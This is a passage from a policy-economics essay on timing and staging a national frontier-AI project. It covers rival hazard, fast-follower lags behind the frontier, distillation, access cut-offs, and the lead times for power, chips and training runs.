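If one government builds early, the other would gain $200 billion a year by catching up, so it will build as soon as the cost falls to $142 billion, 1.4 years from now. A government that builds first at that point gets no lead, because its rival builds at once, and it ends up with $1.73 trillion. Building earlier costs more than the short lead brings in. Both governments therefore do better to wait, even though each would like to be first. Going first pays only if sole possession is worth more than about $220 billion a year on top of the ordinary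 benefit.

Helen Weeds reached a similar conclusion about research races in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (2002). In her model, two firms compete for a patent whose value fluctuates, and research succeeds at an unpredictable time. Depending on the inputs, either one firm starts early to preempt the other, or both wait longer than a firm with no rival would, because each knows that starting its own research would set off a race.

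### Adding the risk of losing to the sum

A treasury can put the threat into its calculation as a yearly hazard h, the rate at which a rival might take the prize while the government waits. The government should then start when the cost has fallen to:

**K = (r + h) × V ÷ (r + h + g)**

V is the total value of the prize, and r and g are defined as before. With no rival, the hazard h is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier threshold. The hazard acts like a higher discount rate, as in McDonald and Siegel's model.

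The table assumes that V is $2 trillion, the present value of $100 billion a year forever discounted at 5%. It also assumes that the project costs $973 billion and that this cost falls 3.9-fold each year.

| Hazard h | Chance of losing within a year | Best delay | Bill at that date | Expected net gain today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.9 years | $71 billion | $1.75 trillion |
| 0.1 | 10% | 14 months | $199 billion | $1.51 trillion |
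| 0.2 | 18% | 10 months | $310 billion | $1.37 trillion |
| 0.5 | 39% | under 5 months | $576 billion | $1.15 trillion |
| 1 | 63% | 1 month | $871 billion | $1.04 trillion |

Starting immediately would yield $1.03 trillion in every row, assuming a government that starts is sure to win. At a hazard of 1, the ideal wait is a month and gains only about $10 billion, so the government may as well start immediately. At a hazard of 0.5, waiting 1.9 years as if there were no rivals would be a bad mistake, since the expected gain would fall to about $670 billion.

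The formula assumes that the loser gets nothing. If the runner-up could still count on a net W, the threshold becomes:

**K = [(r + h) × V − h × W] ÷ (r + h + g)**

With a W of $1 trillion, the best delay is ten months instead of under five at a hazard of 0.5, and almost seven months instead of one at a hazard of 1. How the government values second place therefore matters about as much as its estimate of the rival's speed. Pilz and colleagues suggest that rank matters most in contests such as trading and litigation, where a small edge over an opponent can bring a large reward. Better medicine, by contrast, would be worth having even if another country had it first.

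A constant hazard also overstates the danger in the early months and may understate it later. If rivals start from a run the size of Grok 4's, about 1/240 of the compute the illustrative project needs, and their effective compute grows 15-fold a year, they will reach the requirement in about two years. A government that wanted to finish a 100-day run first could wait about 21 months and pay $90 billion. If rivals have already trained something ten times larger than Grok 4, they will reach it in about 14 months, and the government would have to start within 11 months and pay about $280 billion.

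Anthropic usually books most of its computing 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times, so a treasury that follows filings on such bookings could see a rival's very large expansion coming. But it could not see how much compute AGI requires. If the requirement were surprisingly low, a rival could reach AGI first without placing chip orders large enough to give any warning.

The hazard h depends on which rivals a government worries about. A European government may count the American companies as rivals, while Washington might be content to see one of them win. Amodei argued that China could not match the United States without millions of chips, and that smugglers could hide $1 billion of chips but not $100 billion. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade records consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia, which is small next to the budgets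 above. Epoch AI also reports that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. That suggests a lower hazard from Chinese companies that finance themselves, though a state could make up the shortfall.

### Whether a lead lasts

The case for an early start is strongest if a short lead turns into a permanent one. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models how that might happen between a leading bloc and a following one. In its simplest form, the model tracks a gap in technology and a gap in deployment, meaning how widely each economy uses AI:

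**yearly change in technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap**

**yearly change in deployment gap = c × technology gap + d × deployment gap**

The gaps are on a logarithmic scale. If a is negative, the follower catches up through imitation. If a is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI, so its lead reinforces itself. b measures how much the leader learns by using AI widely, c measures how strongly better technology encourages use, and d, which is always negative, measures how fast the deployment gap closes by itself.

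A lead can grow even if a is negative, as long as b × c is larger than a × d. In one of Sytsma's examples, a and d are both −0.2 and b and c are both 0.9, so b × c is 0.81, a × d is 0.04, and the gap widens. In another, a and d are both −0.25, b is 0.05 and c is 0.1, and the follower catches up. The full model adds capital and hardware, which can limit deployment until the leader reinvests its extra income in more chips.

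Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The two blocs converged in 20% to 24% of runs, depending on the length of the initial lead and the speed of investment. In 39% to 62% of runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer lead made this more likely. With fast investment, the share rose from 46% for a three-month lead to 62% for a two-year lead.

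These percentages are not real-world probabilities, and Sytsma does not present them as forecasts. They depend heavily on a, which Sytsma drew evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. About five-eighths of the runs therefore had a positive a, meaning that the technology lead reinforced itself from the start. Those runs produced 96% of the 100-fold gaps. That works out to roughly 78% of the runs with a positive a ending in a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others.

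The upper limit for a comes from a short calculation. Sytsma assumed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader:

**a ≈ 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5**

The 1.4 is the current yearly growth rate of software efficiency on a logarithmic scale. If followers copied more of the gain, leaving the leader only a tenth, the limit would be about 0.2. No historical record establishes the leader's actual share.

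People who doubt that AGI would give anyone a lasting advantage expect it to spread as earlier general-purpose technologies did, through imitation, investment and the movement of skilled people. The model allows for this, but at a constant rate, so the catch-up rate is the same for a follower 50 times poorer than the leader as for one slightly behind. Sytsma acknowledges that stronger catch-up at larger gaps would turn endless divergence into a very large but finite gap. The model also leaves out alliances and political responses, and assumes that the leader can deploy AGI reliably.

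Sytsma's results on timing are more useful to a government than the percentages. When the follower acted only after the leader's income was five times its own, even a strong programme of restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in only 12% of the runs with self-reinforcing technology, compared with 93% of the runs without it. Acting earlier generally helped more than imposing stronger restrictions. A treasury that believes AI will soon speed up its own development should therefore place little value on being second, while one that doubts this can treat a late start as a recoverable loss, at least on this model's evidence.

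### Whether leaders' AI already speeds up their research

The 2026 evidence is mostly about how much researchers use AI. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents (AI systems that write and test software with little supervision), valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. That pace would multiply spending about 4,000-fold in a year, so it must slow down soon. The figure also doesn't measure results, since a researcher who runs ten times as many agents may not find ten times as many improvements.

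Revenue per employee is a poor measure of algorithmic progress inside AI companies. Anthropic takes in about $14 million per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any other large technology company. Epoch AI says this could reflect productivity gains from AI, but it could equally reflect customers' demand for a scarce product. A convincing test would compare the rate of algorithmic progress inside a leading company with the rate elsewhere, and companies keep the necessary figures secret.

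A modest acceleration in a leader's algorithmic progress would gain it little time. Suppose the leader's algorithms began to improve sixfold a year while everyone else's continued to improve threefold. After two years the leader would have four times the effective compute from the same chips. At the frontier's 15-fold yearly growth, that is a gain of about six months. A permanent lead would require each improvement to speed up the next, and spending on coding agents cannot show whether that is happening.

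### How an agreed slowdown would change the sum

If the leading developers agreed to slow down, a government would face less risk of a rival building AGI first, and the cost of AGI would probably fall more slowly. If an agreement halved the logarithmic growth rate of compute, Whitfill and colleagues' equation again implies that algorithmic progress would drop from threefold to about 1.7-fold a year. With improvements in chips included, the total cost would fall 2.25-fold a year instead of 3.9-fold.

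The effect on the best start date depends on which of the two changes is larger. For a government facing a hazard of 0.5, the best delay without an agreement is under five months.

| Situation | Hazard | Yearly fall in cost | Best delay | Bill at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.5 | 3.9-fold | under 5 months | $576 billion |
| Agreement that rivals keep | 0.1 | 2.25-fold | 17 months | $312 billion |
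| Agreement that leaves out a dangerous rival | 0.5 | 2.25-fold | under 3 months | $808 billion |

An agreement makes waiting less attractive if it leaves out serious rivals, because the government loses the rapid fall in costs but still faces the risk. Covering every serious rival more than triples the optimal delay and cuts the cost by almost half.

Inspection could make such an agreement last. In the example of two governments that both preferred to wait, neither gained by moving first because its rival would respond at once. If one could build in secret for a year, it would have a year of sole possession, and waiting would be much harder to sustain.

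## Following the frontier at a distance as a national strategy

A government that wants neither to wait for years nor to race to be first can fund a fast follower, a developer that aims to stay consistently a few months behind the frontier at lower cost. Leicht writes that Chinese developers and France's Mistral have tried this, with mixed success. The country gets its own models, which no foreign supplier can switch off, while the leading developers pay to discover what works.

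### What the distance saves

The saving depends on the length of the lag. Over that time the leader's training runs grow, and the compute needed to match its older models falls:

**follower's spending ÷ leader's spending = 1 ÷ (5 × yearly reduction in compute needed)<sup>lag in years</sup>**

The 5 is the factor by which frontier training compute grows each year. Chip prices cancel out because both developers buy on the same date. The table gives the cost of the follower's final run as a share of what the leader is spending on its own run at that time. One column uses the threefold rate of algorithmic progress and the other uses Scher's 20-fold forecast of the catch-up gain.

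| Lag | Compute needed falls 3-fold a year | Compute needed falls 20-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 41% | 22% |
| 7 months | 21% | 7% |
| 12 months | 7% | 1% |

If the leader's run costs $10 billion, a follower four months behind would pay between $2.2 billion and $4.1 billion. But with frontier costs growing 3.8-fold a year, keeping the same lag would raise the cost of the $2.2 billion run to $32 billion two years later. A follower with a flat budget would slip between three and a half and six months further behind each year.

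### How far behind the followers are

Most of the evidence on lags comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

For each day, Epoch AI took the most capable open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It measured capability with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests. To allow for error, it repeatedly resampled the test scores and refitted the index. An open model counted as caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the resamples. This standard is lenient, and noisier scores make the measured lag shorter.

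When Epoch AI required the open model's central score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress because the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year. For instance, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. It was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 but behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out five months earlier and scored 153.5.

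Epoch AI gave two reasons why even these figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more to public ones, and leading companies do not always release their best models. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, estimated that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also noted that private tests may overstate the gap, because people who run them often reach open models through third-party hosts, which may serve the models at lower quality.

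In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking skills by four to seven months. The lag was six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025.

The lower figure, four months, comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on them as the best closed models of February. The higher figure, seven months, comes from simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. One of them requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was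 seven months older and not a leader at hacking, so this range describes only the best follower.

AISI treated the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also lacked the active defenders that a well-protected real one would have. AISI warned that its results do not measure other capabilities or predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but rated it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

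Later measurements point to the upper end of AISI's range. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 trailed the frontier by six to seven months on hacking in October 2026, and open models trailed by about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs. These tests differ from AISI's, so the results do not show that the gap widened again. But only the lenient standard and the short hacking tasks give a lag as low as four months, so a treasury would be safer assuming six or seven.

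A new national laboratory might not manage even that. The developers behind these figures already have experienced teams and several generations of models.

### Three ways to do more with less compute

Followers keep up with much smaller budgets. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asked whether greater efficiency could close this gap. It can only if it helps the poorer developer much more than the richer one, since an improvement that benefits both equally leaves the gap unchanged.

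A shortage of compute pushes developers to invent more efficient methods. DeepSeek, for example, devised a less compute-intensive form of attention, the operation by which a Transformer relates words to one another. Developers with small runs can also take more risks on unusual designs, because a failed run costs them less.

Ho nevertheless thought that richer companies probably have an advantage in inventing new methods. Testing ideas takes compute, and some of the most valuable ideas help more in larger runs. Richer companies can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The modern language model, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

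**Copying the leaders' methods.** Once one developer shows that something is possible, others can work on reproducing it. A small academic team that knew only the outline of the design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, built a rival within seven months. The rival scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and used roughly half the compute. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 followed OpenAI's o1 within months and used perhaps a tenth of the training compute, although the amount used for o1 is a guess.

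Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need about three months for a training run, and the leader would move on in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not eliminated their research costs. Leaders also copy, possibly faster than followers do. Ho had heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced o1's reasoning method in about two weeks.

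Ho considered training on a rival's outputs the most promising of the three approaches. Distillation in the strict sense trains a small model on the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next word. Outside customers usually see only the finished text, but that is useful too. Another model can acquire R1's abilities by training on about 4 billion tokens of its output. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens.

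How much distillation saves is uncertain. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Other parts of its training also contributed, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet human judges preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time.

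Small distilled copies of R1 lose much of its ability. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, R1 scores 71.5%, a copy of nearly the same size 62.1%, one about a fifth of the size 49.1%, and the smallest 33.8%. The copy a fifth of the size keeps almost all of R1's score on a mathematics test, so a developer who picks the wrong test can easily overestimate the saving from distillation. Distillation also cannot replace the large-scale reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason in many settings.

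Ho guessed, with low confidence, that distillation makes a tenfold gap several times smaller without closing it, and that followers probably cannot make up the rest by other means. Ho allowed that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models might change this. The evidence is thin, partly because developers rarely admit to distilling. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 was an "illegal distillation" of two American models, but the claim is unproven and the model's developer, Z.ai, did not respond to it.

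A government that only wants to follow the frontier does not need to close the gap with the leader. By the formula above, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training budget would be about ten months behind at the threefold rate and six months behind at the 20-fold rate. The measured lags are closer to six months than ten, which suggests that followers save more than ordinary algorithmic progress would give them. But the comparison is rough, because company spending includes much besides training.

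A follower cannot stop spending. Ho guessed that the lag has stayed fairly steady because the compute gap has too. Ho saw little chance of the compute gap narrowing over the next two or three years, given American export controls and the scale of American data centre construction. Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

### Using models instead of building them

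Some European economists would not spend even what a follower spends on developing models. *The smart second mover*, an essay by Saa-Requejo and a co-author on the blog Silicon Continent, recommended that Europe become a fast and skilled user of AI and leave general-purpose models to others. If several companies sell similar models at falling prices, most of the profit may go to the firms that apply them well. Nineteenth-century America and Germany prospered by applying technology that Britain had developed, and Spotify and SAP likewise built very large businesses on American phone platforms.

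The strategy depends on keeping the model market competitive. Saa-Requejo wanted rules requiring suppliers to offer standard connections, so that customers could switch without rebuilding their systems. He cited the EU law that forced banks to open their systems to other payment firms. Europe would also pool industrial and health data and subsidise AI adoption.

*Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (2024), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, reached a similar conclusion based on costs. Bruegel calculated that the chips for Meta's largest computing centre cost $18 billion, more than twice the EU's supercomputing budget of €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. It projected that a frontier model would cost $60 billion to train by 2030. Even with the computers, European start-ups would lack the products and customers that let American companies recover such sums. Bruegel therefore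 favoured smaller models and specialised models derived from existing large ones, because both need far less computing power.

Bruegel estimated that matching Meta's centre at each of nine European sites would cost $162 billion a year, assuming that chips become worthless in under nine months. But rents for older chips rose during 2026, which contradicts that assumption, so the yearly cost would be much smaller. The lack of customers is a more lasting objection, and it would also apply to a fast follower.

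### Whether the frontier stays open

Users and followers both rely on the leaders to keep selling. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut off Anthropic's Fable 5. Tech Policy Press' *Is Europe getting AI wrong* reported that the order came within days of the publication of *Europe 2031*. That fictional scenario, written by a group that included AI researchers, had placed such an event in 2029.

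Leicht used the shutdown to argue that following the frontier either fails or is unnecessary. If Washington keeps the best models to itself, a follower cannot distil them or even learn what they can do, and having the second-best models is not enough when the best systems decide economic and military strength. If the models stay on sale, a country is better off importing them and spending the money on adoption.

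A closed frontier would also slow the follower's research. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. If its own coding agents become much better than anything outsiders can buy, its lead should grow. For this reason, Leicht expects the lag of roughly four months to lengthen (*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*). Published lags would not show the increase because they cover only models that outsiders can test. If a leader used a model internally for six months before releasing it, a follower four months behind the public frontier would be ten months behind the real one.

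Success at following might cause trouble with the US government, which would have reasons to object. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht said that a follower who reliably stayed four months behind would give American companies only four months to sell each model before a cheap alternative undercut them. If the follower published its models, everyone defending against the dangerous abilities of the latest ones would have the same four months to prepare.

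Grimm was less worried about access in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, another co-written Silicon Continent essay from June 2026. Europe has depended on American software for twenty years without much harm, and a large base of European customers would give American companies a reason to lobby against restrictions. But the administration issued the Fable order for domestic reasons and, by Leicht's account, barely considered its effect on allies, so commercial ties may not prevent another.

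Leicht's dilemma is weaker between its two extremes. Access might stay open for years and then close suddenly, as it did in June. A country with a follower would then still have a recent model and a team able to improve it, although the country would start to fall further behind. Leicht conceded some of this, agreeing that a follower gives secure access for uses that do not need a frontier model and lets a country train models on secret data. Leicht would encourage followers through ordinary economic policy but not through a large public project.

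### How much a few months matter

Grimm argued that small differences in performance matter enormously in business competition, financial trading and legal work, where a slightly better performer can win everything, so "the second mover earns nothing." Mistral's reported revenue is less than 1% of Anthropic's. Meta planned to spend more on chips in 2026 than Germany spends on defence, but was still failing to catch up.

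Revenue is an imperfect test, since it also reflects products, sales staff and reputation, and some evidence points the other way. The chip and AI analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue. Open models can also be much cheaper. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long hacking runs cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For work that an older model does adequately, the newest one may not be worth the higher price.

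Grimm acknowledged that the argument fails if progress slows, because followers would then catch up. Google sells Anthropic millions of chips that its own laboratory could have used, which suggests that Google is less confident of rapid gains.

Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, objected in July 2026 to treating any of this as settled. *Europe 2031* urges Europe to host 15% of the world's AI computing by 2031, in partnership with American cloud companies, in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. Kaltheuner put that at 55 gigawatts, up from about 2 today, which would use more electricity each year than Germany does. The plan makes sense only if the leaders' advantage is real, lasting and valuable to the countries that rent their models. If any of those assumptions is wrong, Europe will have spent the money and deepened its dependence for nothing.

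Kaltheuner pointed out that the lag had shrunk from as much as one or two years in 2023–24 to three or four months, so a lead would last only if that trend broke. The stricter measures put the present gap nearer six months, which is still not a lead of years. Kaltheuner mentioned cheaper hedges, such as training small models or adapting open-weight ones, but did not endorse any.

A simple sum connects these disputes to a budget, if a follower is treated as insurance against losing access:

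**worth paying each year = chance of a year-long cut-off × yearly value of access × share of that value the follower's model preserves**

Suppose access is worth $100 billion a year and there is a 10% chance of losing it for a year. If a six-month-old model preserves 80% of the value, the insurance is worth $8 billion a year. If Grimm is right and it preserves only 10%, the insurance is worth $1 billion. The $2.2 billion run in the earlier example would be well worth its cost in the first case but not in the second. Two years later, the run would cost $32 billion, which is too much in either case unless the value of access or the risk of losing it had also grown.

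The premium is even smaller if the country can download a model as good as its own follower's. As Kaltheuner noted, nobody can recall weights that are already public. New releases are less certain, because companies change their minds. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps its best ones closed, and Meta has wavered over whether to keep publishing its own.

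## Which parts of a national project can be postponed

A government that trains its own model, whether to lead or to follow, needs a site with a grid connection, a power plant, buildings, chips, staff, experiments and a final training run. The earlier calculations used separate dates for buying chips and for training, but otherwise treated the project as a single expense. The government can save a great deal by postponing the chips and the final run, but almost nothing by postponing the power supply.

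| Item | Time to obtain | Price | What a delay loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and grid connection | 2.5 to 5 years in the US | No clear fall | A place in the connection queue |
| Gas power plant | About 4 years, longer for new turbine orders | Rising | A slot at the turbine factory |
| Buildings | 1 to 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt | No clear fall | Months of operation, if power is ready first |
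| Chips | About 6 months, or 2 to 5 years if chipmakers must add capacity | Falling about 23% a year for the same computing speed | Little, until power is ready |
| Staff | Years for an experienced team | No clear fall | Practice, and knowledge of unpublished methods |
| Experiments | Days, on rented chips | Falling as chips and methods improve | Knowledge needed to design the final run |
| Final run | About 100 days | Falling about 74% a year, if algorithms improve threefold | The model's benefits during the delay |

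### Why power comes first

Adding power is slow because equipment is scarce and approvals take years. *The Compute Coalition*, a June 2026 paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that connecting a new power source to the American grid took five years on average in 2023, up from less than two in the early 2000s. Buyers in North America wait more than two years on average for large transformers, and sometimes five.

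Gas turbines are scarcer still. In July, GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). In October, the company expected to have at least 130 gigawatts under contract by the end of the year, and higher prices had helped widen its profit margins (Teleborsa, 2026, *GE Vernova rivede al rialzo guidance 2026 dopo solito terzo trimestre*).

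Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that developers have favoured gas power because it is relatively cheap, runs all day and is fairly quick to build. Long waits for turbines have reduced that speed advantage. A solar farm with batteries takes about two years to build, though its electricity often costs more.

Power is also a small part of the cost. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* gives older estimates of $150 billion for a five-gigawatt data centre, or $30 billion per gigawatt, and $3.5 billion for a gas plant that could power one gigawatt of it. At 5% interest, a government that built the plant a year too early would lose about $175 million. Buying $30 billion of equipment a year too early would lose it $1.5 billion in interest, and the chips would also lose value as better ones appeared.

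### Lead times grow with the size of the project

Epoch AI estimated how long a developer needs between planning a project and putting the resulting model to use, using figures from around mid-2025.

| Main constraint | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
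| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The lead time rises from almost nothing at $30 million to four or five years at $300 billion, a span of four tenfold steps. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is therefore that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year.

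Epoch AI used the rule to argue that spending on computing will grow more slowly than past trends imply. Investors don't know what a much larger system will earn, so they prefer to expand in steps of perhaps tenfold and check the returns before paying for the next. As lead times lengthen, they wait longer to see the returns from each step. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing, growing about 2.2-fold a year. That trend would produce a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but with longer lead times Epoch AI expected one around 2035.

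The rule is rough. Several of Epoch AI's estimates are near the fast end of the historical range, and it said each step might add as little as four months. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and strong political backing might shorten other projects too. The rule also applies to a developer's total computing power, so training runs can keep growing for a year or two if they get a larger share of it.

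Extended slightly beyond the table, the rule gives the illustrative $973 billion project a lead time of about five years. A government could start a project of that size today only by taking over chips and data centres that companies had already ordered, although the earlier calculations assumed it could start immediately. But a government that expects better algorithms to reduce the computing power it needs could order a much smaller project, which would also be ready sooner.

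According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the American sites it tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt. The dates are approximate because Epoch AI infers them from satellite images, permits and company statements, and some are projections. Epoch AI counts from when workers clear the land or begin to build, so a treasury has to add the time spent finding a site and obtaining permits.

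A late site also falls behind rivals' sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a site built to match today's record would have about a tenth of the record capacity if it opened two years from now.

### What a year's delay costs a commercial owner

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries. They counted the costs of construction, chips, electricity and taxes, then estimated income over twelve years from the rental price of Nvidia's GB200 chips, discounting future income at a real rate of 6% a year. They assumed that the chips are busy 70% of the time and that the owner replaces them every four years.

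A one-year delay costs the American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its roughly $10 billion value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million, and losing typical state tax incentives would cost $338 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues concluded that governments should speed up approvals and grid connections instead of subsidising data centres. They estimate that the time to first operation ranges from 22 months in the United Arab Emirates to 42 in Germany, with 24 in the United States.

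The estimated cost of a year's delay is less than the site's income for a year at full capacity, which would be more than $2 billion, or nearly $200 million a month. This is because the owner still gets the income later and has not yet paid for the chips, which arrive near the end of construction. At a 6% discount rate, receiving $10 billion of value a year late costs about $566 million, which is almost all of the estimated cost.

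The model's dollar figures are less precise than they look because they depend on uncertain forecasts of chip rents. The model also discounts cash year by year, so one extra month of delay can make the project look more valuable by pushing the chip purchase into the next year. The finding that delay matters more than electricity prices is more reliable than the exact size of the loss.

Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, a November study, put a higher price on lost time. They added the value of idle computing to the cost of each source of electricity:

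**speed-adjusted cost of energy = (cost of building and running the power supply + idle chip-hours × $2.40) ÷ energy delivered**

Both the costs and the energy are discounted to present values. An H100 rents for $2.40 an hour. A site with 100,000 of these chips needs about 131 megawatts, and a year without power would cost it about $2.1 billion in lost rent, or $1.6 billion per 100 megawatts.

When the cost of idle chips was included, solar power with batteries went from rarely being the cheapest of the modelled options to being the cheapest in 85% of American locations. It takes two years to build, compared with about four for gas and up to five for a grid connection. If gas plants took only three years, solar would still be cheapest in about 55% of locations. The study assumes that developers can get the land without delay and that suppliers can provide direct-current equipment at a scale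 they have not yet reached.

Newkirk and colleagues' estimate of the loss per 100 megawatts is about three times the Carnegie figure because they treat the rent as permanently lost, which assumes the owner already had the chips and could have used them elsewhere. Their figure therefore suits a project whose chips arrive before its power, while the Carnegie figure suits one that has not yet paid for most of its chips.

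### Which of these losses a public project would bear

Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute the cost of delay to late revenue, idle capital and the advantage that early computing gives a model developer. A government that doesn't sell computing has no revenue to lose. It loses the public benefit of having the model during the delay, but the argument for waiting already includes that loss, so adding $550 million per 100 megawatts would count it twice.

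Idle capital costs a government as much as it costs a company. If a ministry spent $10 billion on chips one year before it had the electricity to run them, better chips would reduce their replacement value by about $2.3 billion in that year, at Berg and Ho's rate of improvement. The ministry could recover some of that loss by renting the chips to someone with spare power, but then it would not need to own them yet.

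The advantage of doing the computing early matters only to a government that is racing or whose models speed up its own research, so a government that wants a fixed capability at the lowest price can ignore it.

### A staged plan

If a government starts the illustrative run in three years and algorithms improve threefold a year, the run will need 4.4×10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a twenty-seventh of what it would need today. The plan below uses Berg and Ho's hardware prices and their allowance of a fifth of the budget for other costs. Several other figures are assumptions: a gigawatt of power costs $5 billion, the deposit is a tenth of that, and the site resells for three-quarters of its cost and the chips for half.

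| Stage | Start | Spending | Loss if the government then stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits, grid application and power deposits | Now | $0.5 billion | The deposit, and perhaps a cancellation fee |
| A team of 300 and 2,000 rented chips | Now | About $1 billion a year | The money already spent, plus notice periods |
| Power supply and buildings | Month 6 | $8.3 billion | About $2.2 billion, including the deposit |
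| First half of the chips | Month 24 | $8.5 billion | A further $4.3 billion |
| Second half of the chips | Month 36 | $6.6 billion | A further $3.3 billion |
| Final run | After month 36 | Mainly staff and electricity | Up to 100 days of the chips' time |

The total is about $27 billion. The chips cost $15 billion, compared with $29 billion if the government bought the same computing power today and stored it until the run. Buying them all in month 36 would save another $2 billion, but the team would lose a year of practice on a large machine.

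**Power and sites.** The government can apply for permits before it approves the rest of the budget. It should also pay to join queues for power and turbines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues heard from industry insiders that two-thirds of data centres' requests for power "vanish" when developers have to pay. A deposit secures a place in the queue but does not necessarily fix the price. In February 2026, according to Root's *GE Vernova Is Getting Cash Today for Deliveries in 2030*, the Canadian power producer Maxim Power agreed to pay GE Vernova a non-refundable deposit for a turbine slot before the two had agreed on the turbine's price. Under IRAC's *Slot Reservation Agreement*, a contract in a Canadian regulator's files, the deposit counts towards the purchase price. If the buyer cancels, it loses the deposit and also owes a cancellation fee, which a bank guarantee secures.

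A newly ordered large turbine would arrive too late for this plan. The government would need smaller turbines, solar power with batteries, an existing plant or another buyer's place in the queue. A defence procurement rating like the one the US-China Commission requested might move its order up the queue, though Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that such intervention can go wrong in a fast-moving market.

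The budget for the team and experiments stage allows $3 million per person, close to Leicht's average. Renting 2,000 chips at $2.40 an hour costs about $42 million a year, and cloud companies can often supply thousands at short notice. If the project ends, the agency will have almost nothing to sell from this stage, because the team's knowledge leaves with its members. But this stage is still a cheap way to find out whether the agency can do the work.

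**Chips.** If the government waits until month 24 to order chips, it can first measure two years of algorithmic progress. The first order would be $68 billion if progress had been 1.5-fold a year, $8.5 billion if threefold, and $1.1 billion if sixfold. At $68 billion, the government could postpone the training run, lengthen it or stop. If it bought all the chips today and later gave up, it would lose about $14 billion reselling them at half price.

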